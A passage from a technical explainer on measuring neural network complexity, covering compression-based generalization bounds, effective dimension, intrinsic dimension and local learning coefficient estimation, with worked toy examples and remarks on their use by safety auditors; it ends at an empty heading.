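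For years, bounds of this kind were vacuous for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful ones for pretrained models, treating each document as one example. They had to compress the models so severely that the compressed versions wrote ungrammatical text. In their 2024 work, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which gave them far more data points and allowed much gentler compression. They could then use publicly available versions of LLaMA 2, a family of language models from Meta, at 2 bits per weight:

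| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guaranteed next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

Larger models in this family generally predict text better, but here the largest has the weakest guarantee because its compressed file is about ten times as big as the smallest model's. The guarantee covers newly sampled next tokens for contexts in the dataset, but does not directly cover new contexts.

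Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved a tighter bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Its main penalty grows with the model's description length per training token, rather than with the square root of that ratio as in the earlier bound, so it is much smaller when the ratio is well below one. In their example, which uses typical values of 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of around 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. On Pythia models at 4 bits per parameter, the bound improved as the models grew.

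When Qiu and colleagues put requential lengths into this bound, it became even tighter. It was tighter than the 4-bit version even when they assumed that 4-bit rounding did no damage, and it improved with scale because larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. These are the strongest bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters, but they still concern the average loss on text like the training data. A margin of a nat or more per token leaves ample room for rare, harmful outputs, so a safety team could not use such a bound to rule them out.

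### When a simple network looks complex

All these codes give upper bounds on complexity. A short code proves that a network is simple, because a receiver could rebuild the network from that many bits, but a long code shows only that the compression method used did not produce a shorter one. An untrained network is an extreme case. As Finzi and colleagues note, its architecture and a random seed specify it completely, yet quantising its weights would give a code length proportional to its size.

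A weak compressor can also rank networks in the wrong order. Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same loss and found that, under their code, the length needed to reach that loss shrank as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Part of the difference arises because the larger models use more computing power to encode and decode, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further with the same computing power. Even so, a safety team using only fixed-precision quantisation would have ranked the models in the opposite order and taken the larger ones to be more complex.

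Which code gives the shorter description can depend on the size of the model. For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues estimated length from both 4-bit weights and the prequential regret. Their fitted curve for the regret gives about 19 billion bits at a billion parameters, nearly five times the 4 billion bits of the quantised weights. But the regret grows only with the square root of the parameter count, so the two estimates should cross between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The quantisation method also failed on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, possibly because of a detail of its training schedule, and the team left that model out. Taken at face value, the failure would have made the model look unusually complex.

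The tolerance also creates a problem for safety, because it limits the rise in average loss, and a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens has almost no effect on that average. The compressed model could lose or keep that behaviour without any visible change in the measured length.

### Short descriptions that training misses

Since the answer depends so much on the code, it would help to have a code whose messages are never much longer than any other code's. Shaw and colleagues prove that such codes exist for transformers. They call a family of two-part codes asymptotically optimal if, as the limits on time and memory rise, its shortest message for any dataset comes within a constant number of bits of the shortest under any other two-part code. The constant doesn't depend on the data, so it matters less as datasets become more complex.

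Their proof builds a transformer that can imitate a general-purpose computer. Extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The code then gives each such transformer a description length close to the length of its program, however many weights it has. Because almost nobody would want to train a network this way, the team also designed a more practical version. This version pushes weights towards a few shared values, so that describing them takes fewer bits, and one can try to minimise the resulting length with ordinary gradient methods.

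They tested this version on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers usually learn parity for strings of the lengths seen in training but fail on longer ones. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Model length, bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
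|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Training from random weights did not find the short solution. It produced a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long as that of the hand-built one, and whose accuracy on longer strings was not far above chance. The optimiser was at fault, since the objective gave a much better score to the network that worked on all inputs. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network, the weights settled around one broad cluster, whereas the short solution needed several narrow ones.

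This result comes from one small task with one hand-built solution, but it shows that a trained network's description can be far longer than that of the best solution to its task. A developer can't assume that a network is simple because the task has a simple solution, even when training explicitly rewards short descriptions.

### Readings for the bowl and the cross

A good code would give a longer description for toy loss A from the first section than for toy loss B. Suppose the tolerance is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and the sender and receiver share a random number generator that lists settings with both weights between −1 and 1. The sender transmits the position of the first setting whose loss is within the tolerance. For A, about one setting in 326 qualifies, so the position takes roughly 8 bits. For B, 44% of settings qualify, so a bit or two is enough.

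Urdshals and colleagues use the same idea in their theory, where a setting takes fewer bits to describe if a larger region around it works equally well. To a first approximation, the length is λ log₂(1/tolerance), where λ is the local learning coefficient. With λ equal to 1 for A and 1/4 for B, the lengths are 8 and 2 bits respectively, up to constants that don't depend on the tolerance. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter adds 4 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

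Practical quantisation would not detect this difference. The grid that Urdshals and colleagues use includes zero, and both toy losses have their minimum at zero. Rounding would therefore leave both models' weights unchanged at any grid spacing, and the two models would have the same measured description length.

### Access and cost

Quantisation is the easiest method for an outsider. It requires the weights and a sample of suitable text. Each trial consists of rounding the weights and measuring the loss again, without further training, so anyone with enough hardware to run an open model can do it. Finzi and colleagues estimated the loss from 10,000 sampled tokens with their contexts. The measurements from these trials also provide most of what a compression-based bound requires.

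A prequential code depends on the training run. A developer who trains a language model in a single pass can add up the losses in the training log with almost no extra computation. For a classifier that sees its data many times, someone has to retrain the network as each block arrives. In the example with 400 labels, training from scratch on 100, 200, 300 and then 400 labels would take about 2.5 times as much computation as training the final network alone. A researcher who has only the finished weights can't recover the earlier losses from them.

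Requential coding is the most computationally demanding method. According to Qiu and colleagues, it takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and twice the memory. If the developer has saved copies of the teacher from throughout its training, the computation falls to about 1.33 times. They calculate the length without producing the message, because the time needed to find the right candidates could grow exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. Even with saved copies, measuring a frontier model would require another full training run, which in practice only the developer could carry out.

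## Measuring effective dimension

A weight takes many bits to specify if a small change in it raises the loss, and few if it can move freely. Effective dimension measures this sensitivity without any code for sending the weights. It counts the directions in which the loss curves sharply around a trained setting:

N = Σ h/(h + α)

The sum runs over all the Hessian's eigenvalues h, and α is a positive number that sets what counts as sharp. An eigenvalue much larger than α adds almost 1, one much smaller adds almost 0, and one equal to α adds a half. N therefore need not be a whole number.

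### Which parameters the data determine

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) used it to measure the effective number of parameters that a dataset determines. MacKay credited the framework to Gull and Skilling.

The reasoning starts with a guess about the weights before any data arrive. Each weight has a bell-shaped distribution around zero with variance 1/α, so a large α expresses a strong belief that the weights are small. The data then narrow the distribution. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the variance falls to 1/(h + α), and the share of the original variance that the data have removed is

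1 − α/(h + α) = h/(h + α)

This is the direction's term in N. If α is 1 and h is 9, the variance falls from 1 to 0.1, so the direction counts as 0.9 of a parameter. If h is 0, the data don't reduce the variance, so the direction counts as 0.

The calculation is exact for simple linear models. For a neural network, it approximates the loss near the minimum as a parabola in every direction. The calculation uses the loss summed over all n training examples. Software often reports the average loss instead, which makes every eigenvalue n times smaller, so α must also be divided by n. Two published values of N are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

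Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the measure to explain why very wide networks can predict better than medium-sized ones. They tested whether flat directions are unused in a network of 2,181 parameters that classified points on a plane. When they moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions, every point kept its original label. A move of only 0.1 within the three most sharply curved directions changed the network's classifications substantially.

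That test covered the whole region of the plane that the network was meant to handle, which nobody can do for a language model. The Hessian is computed from a particular sample of data. If a model behaves in some special way only on inputs missing from the sample, the loss may look flat along the weights responsible, and N will not include them.

### The choice of α

Suppose a network has just five parameters, and its Hessian has the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

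| Eigenvalue | Term when α = 1 | Term when α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Effective dimension N | 2.41 | 3.50 |

The network is the same in both columns. Lowering α further to 0.0001 raises N to 4.49, and as α approaches zero, N approaches 5, the number of positive eigenvalues.

The choice of α can also change which of two networks looks simpler. For example, if one network has two eigenvalues of 100 and another has ten eigenvalues of 0.1, with all others zero, their effective dimensions at α = 1 are 1.98 and 0.91, respectively. At α = 0.01 they are 2.00 and 9.09, so the first network now looks simpler.

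MacKay's framework also estimates α from the data. The best value equals N divided by the sum of the squared trained weights. Since N itself depends on α, one alternates between the two formulas until they agree. Maddox and colleagues instead have the user set α as a constant. In one demonstration they used 5 and saw the same trends at other values. That check covers only their demonstration, so anyone comparing two unfamiliar networks should calculate N at several values of α and see whether the ranking holds.

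### When the Hessian is too large to write down

The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian can be found by multiplying it by vectors, without computing the full matrix. To approximate its product with a vector v, one calculates the gradient at the trained weights, calculates it again after moving the weights a tiny distance ε along v, and divides the change in the gradient by ε. Software can compute the exact product by differentiating twice, which takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations.

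The Lanczos method uses these products to estimate eigenvalues. It multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, removes any part of the result that points along earlier vectors, and repeats the process with what remains. After 100 rounds, the method has a 100-by-100 matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on those vectors. An ordinary computer can find the eigenvalues of this matrix almost instantly, and the largest of them closely match the largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian.

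Maddox and colleagues based their estimate for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on 100 eigenvalues. They argue that most of the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero and add little. But an estimate from 100 eigenvalues cannot exceed 100, and many small terms can add up to a large total. If a network had ten million further eigenvalues of 0.0001 each, they would add about 1,000 to N at α = 1 and about 99,000 at α = 0.01.

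Incomplete training can also produce negative eigenvalues. A true minimum has no negative eigenvalues, but training often stops slightly short of a minimum, where the loss still curves downwards in some directions. At α = 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.009 contributes −9 to the effective dimension, which is supposed to be a count. Researchers have to drop such eigenvalues or choose an α well above their size.

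### Training in a random subspace

Intrinsic dimension is a related count that needs no Hessian. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few adjustable numbers are enough to train a network if the directions of movement are random. They fixed the starting weights w₀ and a random matrix P with d rows and k columns, and wrote the weights as

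w = w₀ + Pz

Training adjusts only the k numbers in z, so the network can move in only k random directions out of d. The team repeated the training with larger and larger k, and defined the intrinsic dimension as the first k at which the network reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" first tested its method on a problem with a known answer. A list of 1,000 numbers has to satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. The answer should therefore be 10, and training first succeeded in a random subspace of k = 10 dimensions. Effective dimension gives nearly the same answer. If the loss is the sum of the ten squared errors, the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 200 and 990 of zero, so the effective dimension N is 9.95 at α = 1.

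On MNIST's handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 parameters had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24. Intrinsic dimension also gives an upper bound on description length, because two random seeds and the 750 numbers are enough to rebuild the trained network. Together they take 3.2 kilobytes instead of 793.

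Li and colleagues then repeated Zhang's comparison of true and random labels. A network with 959,610 parameters needed about 750 dimensions to learn the true MNIST labels and 190,000 to memorise random labels for the 50,000 training images, or 3.8 dimensions per label. The two thresholds differ slightly because accuracy on new images is meaningless for random labels, so the team used training accuracy for them. Still, random labels needed about 250 times as many dimensions as true labels, with the same number of parameters in the network.

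Intrinsic dimension, however, describes a learning problem rather than a finished network. The method uses only the ordinarily trained network's score, not its weights. The measured dimension also depends on the network's architecture. When the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, it rose from 290 to 1,400 for a convolutional network, which is built to exploit local patterns, but stayed at 750 for a fully connected one.

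The measured dimension also depends on the 90% threshold. When the team required full performance, the dimension varied widely and could come close to the total number of parameters. Training time may affect the result too. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks that learn to satisfy physical equations reached their usual loss with only ten random directions, but they took longer to do so. A researcher who stopped training early might have concluded that ten directions were too few.

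*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) removes the threshold and the optimiser from the definition. It defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of perfect solutions. Toy loss A has one solution, a point that a random line in the plane will miss, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. The solutions of B form a cross, which a random line is certain to hit, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that B is simpler.

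The exact definition assigns the full parameter count as the intrinsic dimension of any solution set that fits inside a finite region, however large, because a random plane of lower dimension always has some chance of missing it. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest accepting near-solutions, or requiring only a high probability of meeting the set. Li's 90% threshold already does something similar.

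### Two hundred parameters for a language model

The best-known measurement of intrinsic dimension comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using about 3,700 training examples. Their method reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning with 207 adjustable numbers, some of which controlled how much each layer could change. It needed 322 adjustable numbers without those controls.

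The 90% threshold is less demanding on this task than it sounds. *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced the model, reports a score of 90.9% with full fine-tuning, so the threshold is about 82%. *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark that includes the task, reports that 68% of the sentence pairs mean the same thing, so a program that always answers "yes" scores about 68%. The 207 numbers therefore provide roughly 60% of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over a constant answer.

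The 207 numbers specify how to adapt the pretrained RoBERTa model to the task. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret them as a short description of the task for someone who already has the model. The result does not mean that RoBERTa has 207 effective parameters, because its performance still depends mostly on the pretrained weights, as it does with the 13-parameter adapter.

Their other measurements are further evidence against treating intrinsic dimension as the model's complexity. When they pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of each of six tasks fell steadily as pretraining went on. Across many published models, larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions. If low intrinsic dimension meant a simple model, the largest and best-trained models would be the simplest.

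The measured value is an upper limit because it relies on random directions, and fewer well-chosen directions could be enough. A low value is therefore better evidence that an ability is easy to bring out than a high value is that it is hard. This could matter to a safety team that wants to know how little fine-tuning would turn a model towards a harmful task.

### The same function with different curvature

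Effective dimension describes a finished network, but it can change when the network's behaviour does not. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this objection to a family of measures based on how flat a minimum is. It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we multiply the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and divide the weights coming out by 10, the two changes cancel for every input.

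The smallest example has one ReLU, with a positive weight w1 before it and a positive weight w2 after it. The input and correct output are both 1, so the loss is (w1w2 − 1)². Every setting with w1w2 = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. At each of these settings, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(w1² + w2²).

| w1 | w2 | Larger eigenvalue | N at α = 1 | N at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
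| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200.02 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

Rescaling can make an eigenvalue grow without limit, but the eigenvalue's term in N can't exceed 1, so effective dimension is less exposed to rescaling than measures that use the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all of them. In a deep network, though, rescaling can raise many small eigenvalues at once. Dinh and colleagues prove that it can raise all the nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen level, with at most n exceptions, where n is the number of parameters in the smallest layer. For example, if a Hessian has 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues, of which 100 are far above α and the rest are negligible, and the network's smallest layer has 1,000 parameters, rescaling could raise N from about 100 to about 49,000 without changing any of the network's outputs.

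The total volume of the low-loss region is not a useful alternative measure for these networks. Dinh and colleagues show that it is infinite at every minimum where no layer is entirely zero, because the region extends infinitely along the rescaling direction. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by considering only a small neighbourhood of the minimum.

One response is to use a measure that rescaling cannot change. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the lowest value that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues can reach under any rescaling of the layers. For a network with two layers, this is twice the square root of the product of the layers' separate sums. In the example, the sums are 2 and 2 in the first row and 0.02 and 200 in the second, so both rows give 4. N could be handled similarly, by rescaling every network to a standard form before measuring it. This accounts for rescaling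 whole layers, but Dinh and colleagues point out that other ways of rewriting the parameters also change curvature.

Other researchers accept that N can change but argue that this seldom matters. Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation. This rules out comparisons across designs, but the two rows in the table have the same design, so the rule also relies on training to produce similarly balanced weights. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) provides some evidence that it does. The paper confirms that rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp in networks without ReLUs, but finds that training tends towards flat ones.

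Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, grants that it is easy to construct flat solutions that predict badly. He notes that standard training methods, like flatness, depend on the parameterisation, and argues that flatness is still informative because flat solutions are easier to compress.

These replies are fairly convincing for a researcher comparing networks trained with the same recipe. They are much weaker for an auditor, because a developer who wanted a particular value of N could rescale the weights after training without changing the model's behaviour. Effective dimension therefore fails the test that a superficial change should not alter a complexity measure. The exact form of intrinsic dimension does better, since Araya and colleagues prove that it stays the same when the parameter space is stretched, rotated or shifted.

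### Flatness beyond curvature

The toy losses show a different weakness. A has two eigenvalues of 2 at its minimum, so its effective dimension at α = 1 is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. B has two eigenvalues of 0 at the same point, so its effective dimension is 0 for any α.

B's loss rises slowly if both weights move away from zero, so the data do constrain the weights even though B's effective dimension is 0. Effective dimension ranks A and B correctly here, but it could not distinguish B from a model whose output doesn't depend on its weights. For the same reason, the Hessian's rank, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, gives only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient.

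The value for B also depends on where training stops on the cross, although the function is the same at every point of the cross. With w1 at 0 and w2 at 5, one eigenvalue is 1,250 and N is almost 1. With w1 at 5 and w2 at 0, N is 0 again.

Since real networks also have many directions with no curvature, N can miss slow rises in their loss as well.

### Access and cost

Measuring effective dimension requires the weights, the loss function and a sample of data, but no further training. A hundred Lanczos rounds take a few hundred gradient calculations over the sample. Memory is often the tighter limit, because the usual procedure stores one vector per round, each with as many entries as the model has weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 vectors of 32-bit numbers would take 3.2 terabytes. Outsiders can measure an open model this way, but they often lack the original training data.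 The trained weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on other text, which makes negative eigenvalues more likely.

Measuring intrinsic dimension takes many training runs. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 for each model and task in their main comparison, and searched over four learning rates for each run. The random matrix for RoBERTa-Large and 1,000 directions would fill 1.42 terabytes, so they avoided storing it by using the Fastfood transform, which produces the same kind of random directions from a few short lists of random numbers and a fast fixed calculation.

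A well-equipped outsider could make this measurement for fine-tuning on an open model. Training a large model from scratch in a random subspace is harder. Even with the Fastfood transform, Li and colleagues ran short of time and memory when training a network of only 1.2 million parameters on ImageNet, and could report only that its intrinsic dimension was above 500,000.

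## Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient depends on how fast the volume of good-enough parameter settings shrinks as the loss tolerance is lowered. It can therefore detect the slow rises in loss at the centre of toy loss B, which effective dimension misses.

### The volume law

Consider a minimum w* and a small ball around it that contains no setting with a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

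V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. Sumio Watanabe found this law for a model's entire parameter space, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the region around a single minimum.

For toy loss A, the settings with w1² + w2² < ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The area shrinks in proportion to ε with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

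For toy loss B, the condition w1²w2⁴ < ε requires w1 to be smaller than √ε/w2². It is enough to look at the quarter of the square where both weights lie between 0 and 1. If w2 is below ε^(1/4), any w1 is allowed, and this strip has area ε^(1/4). If w2 is above ε^(1/4), integrating √ε/w2² up to w2 = 1 adds ε^(1/4) − √ε. The total is 2ε^(1/4) − √ε, which is 53% at a tolerance of 0.01, as in the table in the first section. As ε shrinks, √ε becomes negligible compared with ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

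When the loss is a product of even powers of the weights, λ can be calculated from the exponents. A weight raised to the power p contributes the candidate 1/p, and λ is the smallest candidate. B's candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so its λ is 1/4. The multiplicity m is the number of weights that tie for the smallest candidate, so the loss w1²w2² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At a tolerance of 0.0001, its good region covers 5.6% of the square, compared with 1% for the loss w1², which has the same λ but m = 1.

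Most losses are not products of powers. Mathematicians can in principle change the coordinates so that the loss near w* becomes such a product, but this is almost always too hard for a real network.

### Half a unit per parameter

In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different functions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum. To keep the loss within ε of its minimum value, the parameters must stay within a distance proportional to √ε of the minimum in each of the d directions. The volume therefore shrinks as (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Steeper curvature makes c smaller but does not change the exponent. Every minimum of a regular model has the same λ, which gives no more information than the parameter count.

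In singular models, λ is less than d/2. A direction in which the loss is perfectly flat adds nothing to λ. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4, provided this rise simply adds to the rises in other directions. Doubling λ gives a rough equivalent number of fully determined parameters, which is 2 for A and 0.5 for B.

The LLC also avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised about curvature. In the single-ReLU example, the loss at both settings curves in one direction and is flat along the other, so λ is 1/2 at both.

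Lau and colleagues prove the general result by considering a smooth, reversible relabelling of the parameters near w* that preserves each model's loss. The relabelling stretches some small regions and squeezes others, but close to w* the stretching factor stays between two positive constants. The new volume therefore lies between two fixed multiples of the old one, and constant multiples cannot change λ or m. The volume does change at any fixed tolerance, so the proof works only in the limit as ε approaches zero.

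Even so, two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. On B's cross, the loss near w1 = 0, w2 = 5 is about 625w1², so λ is 1/2 there but 1/4 at the centre.

The LLC also depends on how the architecture represents functions. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function, at w = 1, has a λ of 1/2. The lookup table, at w = 0, has a λ of only 1/16, because small changes in w hardly affect w⁸ there, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived, since a real network's weights are more like the source code of an algorithm than a parameter that mixes two ready-made ones. They think the LLC might track the complexity of the function itself in neural networks, but nobody has proved that it does.

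### Complexity against fit

Watanabe's theory also gives the LLC a role in learning. For a region of parameter space, the free energy F is the negative logarithm of the total weight that a Bayesian learner gives to the region after seeing n training examples. Lower free energy means more weight. For a region around w*,

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n

where L is the average training loss. The next term, −(m − 1) ln ln n, is usually much smaller.

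A solution can therefore have a low free energy because it fits well or because it is simple, and fit matters more as the amount of data grows. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 460, so the learner favors this simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, those amounts become 1,000 and 576, so the learner favors the solution that fits better.

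The formula holds for Bayesian learning under certain technical conditions. These conditions are guaranteed to hold if some setting of the network's parameters exactly reproduces the distribution that generated the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data.

### Sampling around a trained network

Rearranging the formula gives λ ≈ (F − nL(w*))/ln n, but F is an integral over every parameter at once, and nobody can calculate it for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near w* from the distribution

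p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours settings with low loss. The number β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly it does so, and a smaller β lets the samples spread to worse settings. The second term penalises squared distance from w*, with a strength of γ, so that the samples stay near the trained network. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

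We can see why this works by ignoring the distance penalty and assuming the volume law with m = 1. The number of settings at each level of excess loss then grows as a power of that excess, while the first term makes high levels exponentially less likely. Together, these effects give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

Lau and colleagues recommend β = 1/ln n, which Watanabe had derived for estimating free energy. With n = 10,000 examples, ln n is 9.21 and nβ is 1,086. If the average loss of the samples is 0.05 above the loss at w*, then λ̂ is 0.05 × 1,086, or about 54. A regular model with that λ would have about 109 parameters.

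Drawing the samples takes most of the work. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

(η/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data. The first part of the bracket moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards w*. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, with variance η. The software records the batch loss at every step. After thousands of steps it discards the early losses, averages the rest and applies the formula for λ̂.

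### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues published the settings for all their experiments:

| Network | Step size η | Localisation γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2,500 or 3,000 |
| Fully connected, 1.86 million parameters, trained on MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 |
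| Two-layer transformer, 3.36 million parameters | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 draws |

The step sizes differ by a factor of 50,000, so a value that suits one network can be badly wrong for another. In Lau and colleagues' experience, step size is the setting that matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough in the time available and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push λ̂ up, sometimes until the software fails to return a number.

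A more exact sampling method would accept or reject each step with a calculated probability. Lau and colleagues use that probability only to gauge numerical error, and aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower average means there is too much error, and a smaller step should reduce it. They recommend a larger step in this case, apparently by mistake, since they also warn that large steps cause instability.

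Chain length is easier to judge. The recorded loss starts at the trained network's value and climbs as the samples spread out. It should level off before averaging begins, because even a slow upward drift can mean that λ̂ is much too low. In the deep linear and ResNet-18 experiments, the team discarded the first 90% of each chain as burn-in. Running several chains also helps, because widely different results mean that none of them is reliable. The transformer estimate used 20 chains.

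If the localisation strength γ is too low, the chain may drift to a place with lower loss than w*, and λ̂ becomes negative. If it is too high, the pull towards w* outweighs the loss, and λ̂ stops reflecting the loss landscape. Lau and colleagues suggest γ values between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, along with smaller steps and a longer chain.

Even a perfect sampler gives an answer that depends on γ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive the exact result for a loss that is a parabola in every direction:

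λ̂ = ½ Σ h/(h + γ/(nβ))

This is half the effective dimension of the previous section, with α equal to γ/(nβ). The five-parameter network used there, with eigenvalues from 100 down to 0.0001, shows the effect. Its true λ is 5/2. With nβ at 1,086, the estimates would be:

| γ | α = γ/(nβ) | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| True value | | 2.50 |

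Changing the temperature has a similar effect, because only the ratio of γ to nβ matters in this formula. The recommended value of β in theory is 1/ln n, but practice varies. Lau and colleagues used 1/ln 100 for the transformer, which had trained on about 5 billion tokens. This is nearly five times the value that the token count would give.

Estimates made with different sampler settings are not directly comparable. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the team tuned the sampler once for each set of training runs and kept those settings for every network in the set. Some estimates still diverged or came out negative. The team removed these by hand and reports that they were too rare to change the curves. An evaluator comparing two models should report how many estimates failed for each model, because failures may be more common for one of them.

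### Networks with a known answer

To test the estimator's accuracy, researchers need networks whose true λ they can calculate. Deep linear networks are the most realistic such networks. They have several layers of weights but no nonlinear activations, so the whole network computes the same function as a single matrix. Their loss landscapes are still singular, because many combinations of layers multiply out to that matrix. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers and a correct output of zero. Its loss is w1²w2², which has the λ of 1/2 and multiplicity of 2 worked out above.

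In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient, λ, of deep linear networks of any depth and width. Lau and colleagues used it to plot λ for networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, and found that λ fell as the networks got deeper, even though extra layers add parameters.

They then tested the estimator on 545 randomly generated networks, in six groups from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. For each network they set the weights at random, often with some layers deliberately simplified, and used the network itself to produce the training data, so the true minimum was known. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range. They remained accurate when the team measured at a minimum found by ordinary training instead of the known one, as is necessary with real networks.

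This is good evidence that the sampler works on large singular landscapes. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the lowest λ among all the best settings, whereas the estimator measures λ at one of them. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close in deep linear networks but are not certain. They also tuned the sampler separately for each group of network sizes, and some runs failed when their chains diverged.

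No comparable test exists for transformers. Mathematicians have calculated or bounded the learning coefficient for a few other kinds of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer, but Urdshals and colleagues confirm that the true LLC of a large transformer is unknown. They therefore use compression of the Pythia models as an indirect check. They say the main limitations of their work are sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

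Other checks show that the estimates are consistent but not that they are correct. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower, more exact sampler on a small ReLU network, and the two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. For the fully connected MNIST network, λ̂ was around 1,000 and varied little across 80 training runs. Ten separately trained copies of the small transformer also gave similar values, all a small fraction of the parameter count. A sampler with a constant bias would also pass these repeatability checks.

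Lau and colleagues also tested rescaling by multiplying one layer of a ReLU network and dividing the next, over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates did not change, but only after the team adjusted the sampler by hand for each rescaling. Without this, it would have needed impractically small steps. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer has rescaled a network would have to learn the right adjustment during sampling. Lau and colleagues say standard methods can do this, but they did not test it. The basic estimator may therefore lack the true LLC's invariance to rescaling.

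### Where the theory stops

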